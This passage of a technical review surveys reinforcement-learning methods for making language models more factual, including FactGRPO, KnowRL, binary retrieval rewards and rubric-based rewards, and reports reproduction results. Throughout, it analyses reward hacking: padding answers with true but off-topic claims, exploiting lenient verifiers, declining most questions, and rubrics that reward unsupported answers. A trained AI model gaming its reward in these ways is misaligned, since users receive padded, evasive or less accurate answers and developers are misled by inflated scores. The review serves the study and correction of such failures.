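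Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, put claim-checking inside the reinforcement learning loop. Amatya and colleagues call this method FactGRPO. The model reasons before it answers, and VeriScore checks the answer while training is under way. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, which is far too slow for this. By running the steps in parallel on 32 GPUs, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut that to less than five seconds. (*VeriFastScore* (2025) is another attempt at a faster version.)

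KnowRL, from 2026, also uses GRPO, but on questions with known short answers. As Amatya and colleagues describe it, a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer earns 1. The model also earns points for using the right format and, after a wrong answer, for accurate claims in its reasoning. Ignoring these extra points, a model with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average by answering. This is more than the 1 point for declining only if $p$ is above two-thirds, so the model should answer only when it is more than two-thirds sure.

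FAITH, also from 2026, first estimates the model's knowledge by sampling several answers to each question and measuring how consistent they are. It adds this estimate to the prompt, then trains the model with PPO, rewarding it for responding appropriately, which can mean declining to answer. A separate final stage uses retrieved evidence to correct the answer.

The published gains are hard to compare because each paper used its own models, questions and measures:

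| Method | Main published result |
|---|---|
| FLAME | Precision on biographies rose to 47.9%, from 42.3% with ordinary training |
| FactAlign | F1 at 100 rose by 24.8 points for a 2-billion-parameter model |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions rose from 1.9% to 4.6% |
| FactGRPO | Average precision on six sets of long-answer prompts rose from 45.0% to 68.1% |
| FAITH | Precision on questions the model seemed able to answer rose by about 10 points |

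### How true but irrelevant claims earn reward

FactGRPO's reward for a properly formatted answer is

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu w$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a language model picks the answer over one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. In their main model, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set the detail weight $\lambda$ to 0 and the comparison weight $\mu$ to 0.1.

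Even with the detail weight set to zero, a model can raise its reward by padding. Suppose an answer makes 12 claims, of which 10 are supported. The first term is $10/13 \approx 0.77$. If the model adds eight true but irrelevant claims, the term rises to $18/21 \approx 0.86$. The increase of 0.09 is nearly as large as the 0.1 that the answer receives for winning the comparison. Padding therefore raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of winning by more than about 88 percentage points.

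Chen, Kulikov and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They added the comparison to discourage such answers, and tested several versions of the reward on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
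|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with $\lambda = 0.1$ | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the best precision had the lowest win rate with the judge. Claim-checking cannot detect this form of reward hacking, because every added claim is true. The comparison brought the win rate back above 50%, so the answers as a whole were no worse than the original model's. The model may still have been padding, since a more accurate answer can win despite some irrelevant material. Because of the cost, the researchers did not have people check any of these results.

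### The 2026 reproduction

Amatya and colleagues first tried to repeat each method in its own set-up, using the released code, data and models where these existed. None of the published results reproduced in full:

| Test | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, precision on biographies against ordinary training | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
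| FactAlign, retrained, F1 at 100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, released model, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH without its final retrieval stage, precision | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

KnowRL's result looks like a success on a measure that excludes questions the model declines. Its released model declined 93% of the 500 questions, compared with 10% for the starting model, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

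The failed attempt to retrain FactAlign is harder to interpret. Amatya and colleagues attribute the missing gain to leaving out the general preference data that Huang and Chen had mixed in. They point out that the original paper also reported a lower score without that data, but the drop was only from 61.74 to 61.33. If 61.74 is the full method's score, as it appears to be, such a small drop can't explain the loss of a nearly 25-point gain. FactAlign's released model, which was trained from a different starting model, did beat that starting model by 2.7 points.

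For a fairer comparison, Amatya and colleagues then trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with each method. They used two sets of short questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of prompts for long answers: biographies and Alpaca-Fact, a collection of factual requests. VeriScore checked the long answers. The researchers also recalculated its scores after another language model had removed off-topic claims:

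| Model | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Claims per biography | Precision on biographies | F1 on biographies, on-topic claims | F1 on Alpaca-Fact, on-topic claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 0.492 |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 0.478 |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 0.500 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 0.489 |
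| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 0.012 |

("Untrained" here means without any of the five methods.)

No method was substantially better than the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but only because its answers averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. They were this short mainly because its first training stage used short answers to quiz questions.

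FactGRPO produced the only genuine improvement that was statistically significant, raising F1 on biographies by 0.017 over the untrained model when only on-topic claims were counted. This result depends on the choice of $K$, which Amatya and colleagues had fixed at 20 for biographies and 19 for Alpaca-Fact, using the median claim counts from an earlier round. Including the latest FactGRPO run would have raised these values to 23 and 21, and the gain would no longer have been significant.

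FactGRPO also lost more than 18 points on TruthfulQA. Accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% after supervised training, before the reward was used, so the reward did not cause the drop. In every method, the reward or preference stage changed the results very little. Methods that sampled fresh answers throughout training did no better than those that used fixed data.

### Did training make the padding worse?

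For every method that still produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained true but off-topic claims. In one example, FactGRPO's answer about a garden designer named Diego Suarez consisted of a disclaimer that it had no information about him, an explanation of what garden designers do, and a list of famous ones. The answer earned 0.93 for precision. The disclaimer alone would have earned 0, because it contains no supported claims. This example comes from a first run, in which Amatya and colleagues left out the comparison term, but a second run with the full reward led to much the same behaviour.

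They describe this as reward hacking, and FactGRPO's reward does rise with the number of off-topic claims in an answer. But only 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims, which is at the bottom of the range across methods, and the average reward barely changed during training. The reproduction therefore shows that padding raises the reward, but not that training on the reward produced more padding. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence for that, since precision and the number of supported claims rose while the judge rated the answers lower.

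### How the choice of measure changes the result

The scores depended much more on how Amatya and colleagues measured them than on the method. When they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that produced long biographies. The article supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it.

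Removing off-topic claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. FactGRPO lost the least precision on biographies but the most on Alpaca-Fact. Varying $K$ could change the F1 of the same answers by more than 0.1. Two runs of the extraction step gave identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

Results on the short questions depended on which model judged the answers. Replacing GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA and raised the untrained model's measured accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. FactGRPO and FAITH still did much worse than the rest.

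Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims they both judged for web support. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, as the hidden tests in *DeepFact* showed. VeriScore matched the two researchers on 84% of the claims where they agreed with each other. They agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

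VeriScore therefore makes answers look less accurate than they are. If those rates held for all biographies, a measured precision of 35% would be about 57% if humans judged the claims. This is a rough estimate, because the sample had equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic claims and left out cases where the researchers disagreed. Leung and colleagues found the same tendency in judges that check citations. Used as a reward, such a checker would penalise many claims that its own evidence supports.

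The relevance filter was also too strict. The researchers agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the true effect of off-topic claims is probably smaller than the measured drops in precision.

### The case for the methods

Amatya and colleagues tested versions of most of these methods that used less compute. Their FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the original training. Throughout the common comparison, they trained only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had trained the whole model. Amatya's team ran each method only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

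In the common comparison, FAITH lacked its final retrieval stage, which accounts for most of its published gain. FLAME was also at a disadvantage. Its central idea is to train a model on its own answers, but Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B partly on answers from Llama 2 70B. FLAME's pilot study found that learning from a better-informed source can lead a model to make up more facts.

A rebuild of FLAME at its original size improved factual precision by about half the published amount. The lower win rate could be due to the different reward models and newer judge that the rebuild had to use. FactAlign's released model also made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported claims than its starting model.

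The reproduction is therefore good evidence that a developer cannot expect large gains from scaled-down versions of these methods. It is much weaker evidence against large gains from full training, especially for FactGRPO. Padding would still be a problem with full training because it follows from the formula.

### Penalising contradictions instead of counting claims

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, checked the whole answer instead of extracting claims from it. In their method, binary retrieval-augmented reward, a language model compares the answer with passages from web pages collected in advance. The answer earns 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any, so adding true but irrelevant claims cannot raise the reward.

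An all-or-nothing reward can work for long answers here because it penalises only claims that evidence contradicts, which are much rarer than claims a search cannot confirm. In Song and colleagues' sample, evidence contradicted 2.8% of claims. At that rate, if errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims would pass about 43% of the time.

The same arithmetic favours short answers. With 14 claims instead of 30, the chance of passing rises to 67%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, the average number of claims in its biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly learned which claims to leave out.

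Training with the binary reward cut the share of incorrect claims across two sets of long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. Training on VeriScore cut it to 40.6%, but also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.9 for the binary reward. The comparison seems to use VeriScore without FactGRPO's extra term for overall quality, so it doesn't show that the binary reward beats the full FactGRPO reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues also say they stopped training when any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. The VeriScore run's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so it is unclear how they applied this rule.

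The binary reward gives full reward to very short, uninformative answers because they contain nothing to contradict. It relies on the penalty for drifting from the original model to discourage them. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the model learned to write such answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. The reward also doesn't penalize invented claims that no retrieved page contradicts. Even after training, 45.8% of the claims in the model's biographies were unsupported.

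On short questions, the model can earn the reward by admitting that it does not know. After training, it declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, which covers people and things of varying fame. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers told it to guess, it was as accurate as it had been before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

### Marking unreliable steps before answering

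Calibration-aware generation uses claim checks to build training examples instead of rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models reason about a question and write an answer. They used VeriScore to check the claims in each reasoning step, then marked the step as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 rewrote the answer to remove or tone down anything that came from an unreliable step. The researchers then trained the models to produce the reasoning, the marks and the revised answer by themselves.

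If the model's reasoning about penicillin includes both the 1940 mouse experiment and the policeman's recovery, the model can mark the recovery as unreliable, leave it out of the answer and keep the rest. A model that can only answer or decline would have to risk the error or give no answer.

Luo and colleagues also trained the same models with a VeriScore reward and with the binary reward. The table gives average F1 at $K$, multiplied by 100, on five sets of prompts for long answers:

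| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |

Learning from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised the two smaller Qwen models' scores further, to 66.1 and 70.6. The three Qwen models' answers became 56–63% shorter. The marks seem to affect what the model writes, because answers became longer when the researchers changed unreliable marks to reliable ones and shorter when they did the opposite.

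The results for the two rewards give separate evidence on the earlier methods. Both rewards improved Llama by more than six points, which supports the view that Amatya and colleagues' short runs understated what such training can do. Both did almost nothing for the smaller Qwen models, even though Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large gains on them. The different measures may explain part of this discrepancy, because F1 at $K$, unlike the share of incorrect claims, can penalise a model for making fewer supported claims.

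The comparison favours Luo and colleagues' own method, because VeriScore supplied both the training marks and the final scores. GPT-5 also rewrote the training answers and did the final checking. Their main measure gives full credit to off-topic claims, so the table cannot show whether the remaining claims answered the question. One way to reward relevance is to list facts that a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards coverage of such a checklist as well as truthfulness.

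## Training models on rubric scores

A reward that only checks claims gives the policy little reason to cover what the reader needs to know. A rubric can provide that reason because it lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) credits the idea of training on written criteria to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that applied the same principles to every prompt.

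### From criteria to a reward

A generative judge, the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns its verdicts into one number. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this version:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k \, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k| \, (1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as true of the answer and 0 otherwise. Weights are positive for things the answer should contain and negative for faults. The reward ranges from 0 to 1.

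Suppose a rubric for the penicillin question has a weight of 4 for Fleming's discovery, 3 for the Oxford group's experiments, 2 for the move to mass production, and −1 for false claims. An accurate answer that leaves out mass production earns 4 + 3, plus 1 for avoiding false claims, so its reward is 8/10, or 0.8. A complete answer with several invented details earns 4 + 3 + 2, so its reward is 0.9 and training would favour it over the accurate answer.

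The accurate answer would score higher only if the penalty for errors were larger than the credit lost for the missing item. Even then, one wrong date would bring the same penalty as ten invented claims, and there would be no penalty in either case if the verifier didn't detect the errors.

Developers can also score answers without calculating a weighted sum. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the verifier reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

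### The case for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models turn reference answers into rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, averaging seven or eight criteria each. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these rubrics with GRPO, using GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Implicit aggregation worked best. Compared with training on a plain mark out of 10, it raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing because that test is not graded with rubrics.

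A further experiment, which trained and tested on separate parts of HealthBench, helps show where the benefit came from:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Mark out of 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

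About two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9% came from giving the judge a reference answer. Much of a rubric's benefit may therefore come from the knowledge it contains, which the judge would otherwise have to supply itself.

Penalties contributed much less. Gunjal and colleagues found that leaving out the criteria for common errors, which they call pitfalls, made no difference to the score. They suggest that models are poor at predicting which errors a policy will make. One of their published rubrics, on treating a patient with severe acidosis, offers 22 points for things to include and only 1 point for a pitfall. That single pitfall penalises leaving out a warning rather than stating something false.

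*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compared rubrics with scalar reward models. The researchers generated answers of varying quality to real user requests, then had a 72-billion-parameter model list the ways an answer could fail. The same model scored new answers on each item on the list, and small programs helped with things like word counts. The researchers used the scores to choose preference pairs for DPO.

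Checklist training improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five tests. Training on a leading Skywork scalar model gave mixed results. It raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for checklists. But on FollowBench, which measures how often an answer satisfies every constraint in a request, it lowered the score from 71.4% to 69.5%, while checklists raised it to 75.3%. The Skywork model still scored higher than the checklists on RewardBench, which fits Malik and colleagues' finding that a reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to its value in reinforcement learning.

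In early runs, the policy sometimes exploited a loophole by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added a criterion to every checklist that the response be direct and contain no off-topic material. All five tests measure instruction following or general chat quality, so they don't show whether checklists make long answers more accurate.

### Rubrics that change during training

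*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied rubrics to long factual reports. Its 8-billion-parameter model searches the web and scientific papers, then writes an answer with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 used search results to write rubrics for most of the prompts, so that the criteria would not depend on its memory.

During training, GPT-4.1 also read each group of answers, along with the searches behind them, and added new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that one of the answers had found. Others penalised bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to make the citations look precise. To limit computation, Shao and colleagues removed added criteria on which every answer in a group scored the same, and kept those on which scores varied most.

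This makes sense with GRPO, where anything that affects all the rewards equally cancels out. But a penalty also disappears from the list once no answer in a group triggers it. If the policy later resumes the penalized behavior, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, slightly above the 64.9 scored by OpenAI's much more expensive Deep Research. The changing criteria contributed only a small part of this gain, since leaving them out lowered scores by at most 2 points. In a shorter test with fixed rubrics, the average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 when the rubric writer could search and to 55.6 when it could not. In both cases, almost all of the gain came from a benchmark on scientific literature, while the other three scores barely changed or fell.

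All four benchmarks also use rubrics, though people wrote or checked those rubrics. A policy that learned to satisfy rubrics without writing better answers could therefore score well.

### When the verifier gives credit too easily

Mahmoud, Gunjal and colleagues tested whether gains in rubric reward are real. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific rubrics using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o mini, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong verifier agreed with it on 92% of both.

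Under the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly started to credit. They calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected:

| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
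| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures probably understate the errors, because a credit did not count as wrong if even one panel judge accepted it. The rise could have occurred without the policy becoming better at exploiting the verifier's errors, since mistakes make up more of the new credits as real improvements run out, even if the verifier errs at the same rate. Either way, by the end of training, the answers in medicine did not meet most of the newly credited criteria.

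HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended. Wrong credits also rose when policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained with the weak verifier.

Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. The examples here are illustrative:

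| Verifier's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of what the criterion requires | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the mouse experiment and its result, but the answer omits the result |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for the patient's death, but the answer says only that the drug ran out |
| Accepts something less specific or merely related | 29.4% | The criterion asks how factories grew the mould, but the answer says only that output increased |

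The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They gave the policy the rubric, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would have been to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training.

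### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A better verifier solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong verifier to train a policy on medicine, then had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The policy did less badly in science, but it still won only 37.6% of comparisons there when the judges had no rubric.

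A possible reason is what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

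This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would help. They trained each version only once, and the panel may overlook the same problems as the verifiers. On single criteria, the panel judges agreed with expert graders about as well as physicians agree with each other on HealthBench, but that does not validate the panel's overall preferences, on which the 78.4% depends.

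*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal using criteria from physicians. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Its score for coverage, meaning how many of HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria its answers met, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score for appropriateness, meaning whether its answers got the main decision right for that user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians had agreed on a separate set of criteria for appropriateness.

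The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. In another answer, the instruction to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

The effect depended heavily on the type of task. The researchers trained a separate policy for each domain and had two judges compare it with the untrained model, without a rubric:

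| Domain | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

(The changes in appropriateness come from samples of 200 prompts, so the medical figure differs slightly from the one above.)

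Both judges preferred the trained policies in dialogue and writing, although GPT-5.6-luna was nearly evenly split on dialogue. In science, the judges almost completely disagreed. This disagreement is a reason not to rely on any single judge's preference, with or without a rubric, and it makes the 78.4% from Mahmoud and colleagues' panel a less reliable measure of quality.

### Making criteria depend on each other

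*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem mainly to adding up the scores for each criterion. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the crucial decision can make up the lost reward with easier items. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured the change in reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. Adding an unnecessary high-risk medical test did not lower the reward.

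ProRubric has a language model sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. In medicine, the groups might cover ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels that credit if the answer makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care.

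In the penicillin example, suppose Fleming's discovery, the Oxford experiments and the ban on false claims form one group, and mass production forms another. The accurate answer that omits mass production still earns 0.8. The complete answer that contains false claims loses all 8 points of the first group and earns only 0.2, so training now favours the accurate answer.

The researchers compared several ways of using the medical rubrics:

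| Reward during training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, but grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. In medicine, asking for one overall mark (Gunjal and colleagues' implicit aggregation) did as well as ProRubric and is simpler. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while using one overall mark and grouping the original criteria each recovered at most 3.2.

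These results do not rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave out important faults. Most of the loss in medicine remained however the criteria were combined, and ProRubric's failure clauses cover faults that the original rubrics did not mention. ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because the groups themselves are added together and extra material can still earn reward.

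Reinforcement learning may not have been needed here. Supervised training on example answers released with the rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about the same level as ProRubric, though the resulting model did worse on multiple-choice tests of medicine and science.

### Rubrics that reward an unsupported answer

A rubric can also require something false. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 169 questions that could not be answered from the supplied evidence. One question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and no such probability.

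A rubric from a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if the absence of trials proved that there was no effect. An answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence did not support any figure scored 36.

To measure how common such failures are, Qin and colleagues showed each rubric to Claude Opus 5 and had it write the highest-scoring answer it could, honest or not. They counted the rubric as exploited if that answer made unsupported claims and scored at least as high as an honest one. Across 150 questions, 8% of the rubrics from the best of 11 models were exploited, compared with 26% of those from the worst. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the lowest rate for any model was 36%.

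There was no exploitation on those 45 questions when the rubrics were written from the researchers' own notes on what the evidence supported. This is partly because the same notes determined which answers counted as dishonest. Still, the result shows that sound rubrics are possible for these tasks.

The exploitation rates depend heavily on the final check for dishonesty. Three versions of that check gave rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for the same 45 rubrics and answers. The study also used deliberately impossible questions, and a policy in training does not normally see the rubric. The study therefore shows that capable models write exploitable rubrics, but not how often a policy would exploit them in ordinary training.

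### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses similar attacks to improve rubrics. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The system accepts the revision only if it lowers the bad answer's reward and a reviewing model approves the new criteria. This continues for up to seven rounds.

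In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

Across nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

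Repairing the rubric works less well in principle for long factual answers, because a policy can produce far more false details than a rubric can list. A check on the location of Paris won't catch a false claim about its history. The judge that confirms defects must also recognise that a claim is false, which is hardest for the obscure facts that cause the most trouble elsewhere.

### Changing the criteria at random

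Another repair, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random 30–50% of its criteria at each training step. It scores all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The aim is to stop the policy from earning reward every time with the same trick, such as opening each answer with a tidy summary to look well organised.

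They trained on medical and scientific rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the verifier and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge on separate benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's scores were as follows:

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% removed | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
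| About 50% removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

(The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.)

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would produce a far better science model than using dropout and training to the end. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric contains three versions of the same requirement, removing each independently with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50% and further improved the stronger judge's scores. Neither version adds penalties that the rubric lacks, so a response still loses no points for a made-up claim that no criterion mentions.

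### Combining evidence checks with key points

Claim-checking and rubrics have complementary weaknesses, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, combined them in one reward:

$$R = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,P$$

$G$ is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentences in the answer, and 0 otherwise. $C$ measures how many of the rubric's key points the answer covers. Required points contribute up to 0.8 of $C$, and optional points add at most 0.2 once the answer covers all the required ones. $P$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

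Suppose the penicillin rubric has three required points and no optional ones. An accurate answer that covers two of them has $C = 0.8 \times 2/3 \approx 0.53$ and earns at least 0.71. A complete answer with one false sentence has $G = 0$ and $C = 0.8$, so it earns at most 0.42.

The evidence check is still very coarse. An accurate answer that covers none of the key points earns at least 0.5, more than the complete answer with one error. After the first false sentence in an answer, further ones do not lower $G$.

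Wang and colleagues trained two small models on different parts of this reward. "Supported" is the share of answers that passed the evidence check, and "coverage" is the average value of $C$, as a percentage:

| Reward during training | Qwen3-4B, supported | Qwen3-4B, coverage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, supported | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.6% | 36.4% |
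| Evidence only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 51.2% | 16.3% |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 14.9% | 52.8% |
| Evidence and key points, half each | 25.8% | 48.0% | 49.9% | 45.7% |
| Full combination | 27.3% | 49.9% | 38.2% | 46.1% |

Rewarding only evidence taught both models to leave things out. Rewarding only key points raised the average number of factual sentences in Qwen's answers from 16 to 36, but cut the share of answers that passed the evidence check by more than half. Both combined rewards improved support and coverage in both models. For the DeepSeek model, the simpler combination kept nearly all the benefit of the evidence-only reward and nearly tripled its coverage.

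The evaluation used much the same instructions for judging support and coverage as the training reward did, so some of the gain could come from learning to score well with that kind of judge. The improvement was largest when the prompt supplied source documents. When the models wrote biographies from memory after training with the full combination, none of Qwen's answers passed the evidence check, and 4% or 17% of the DeepSeek model's passed, depending on the judge. Wang and colleagues attribute the low pass rates to gaps in the models' knowledge of the people, which the training did not address.
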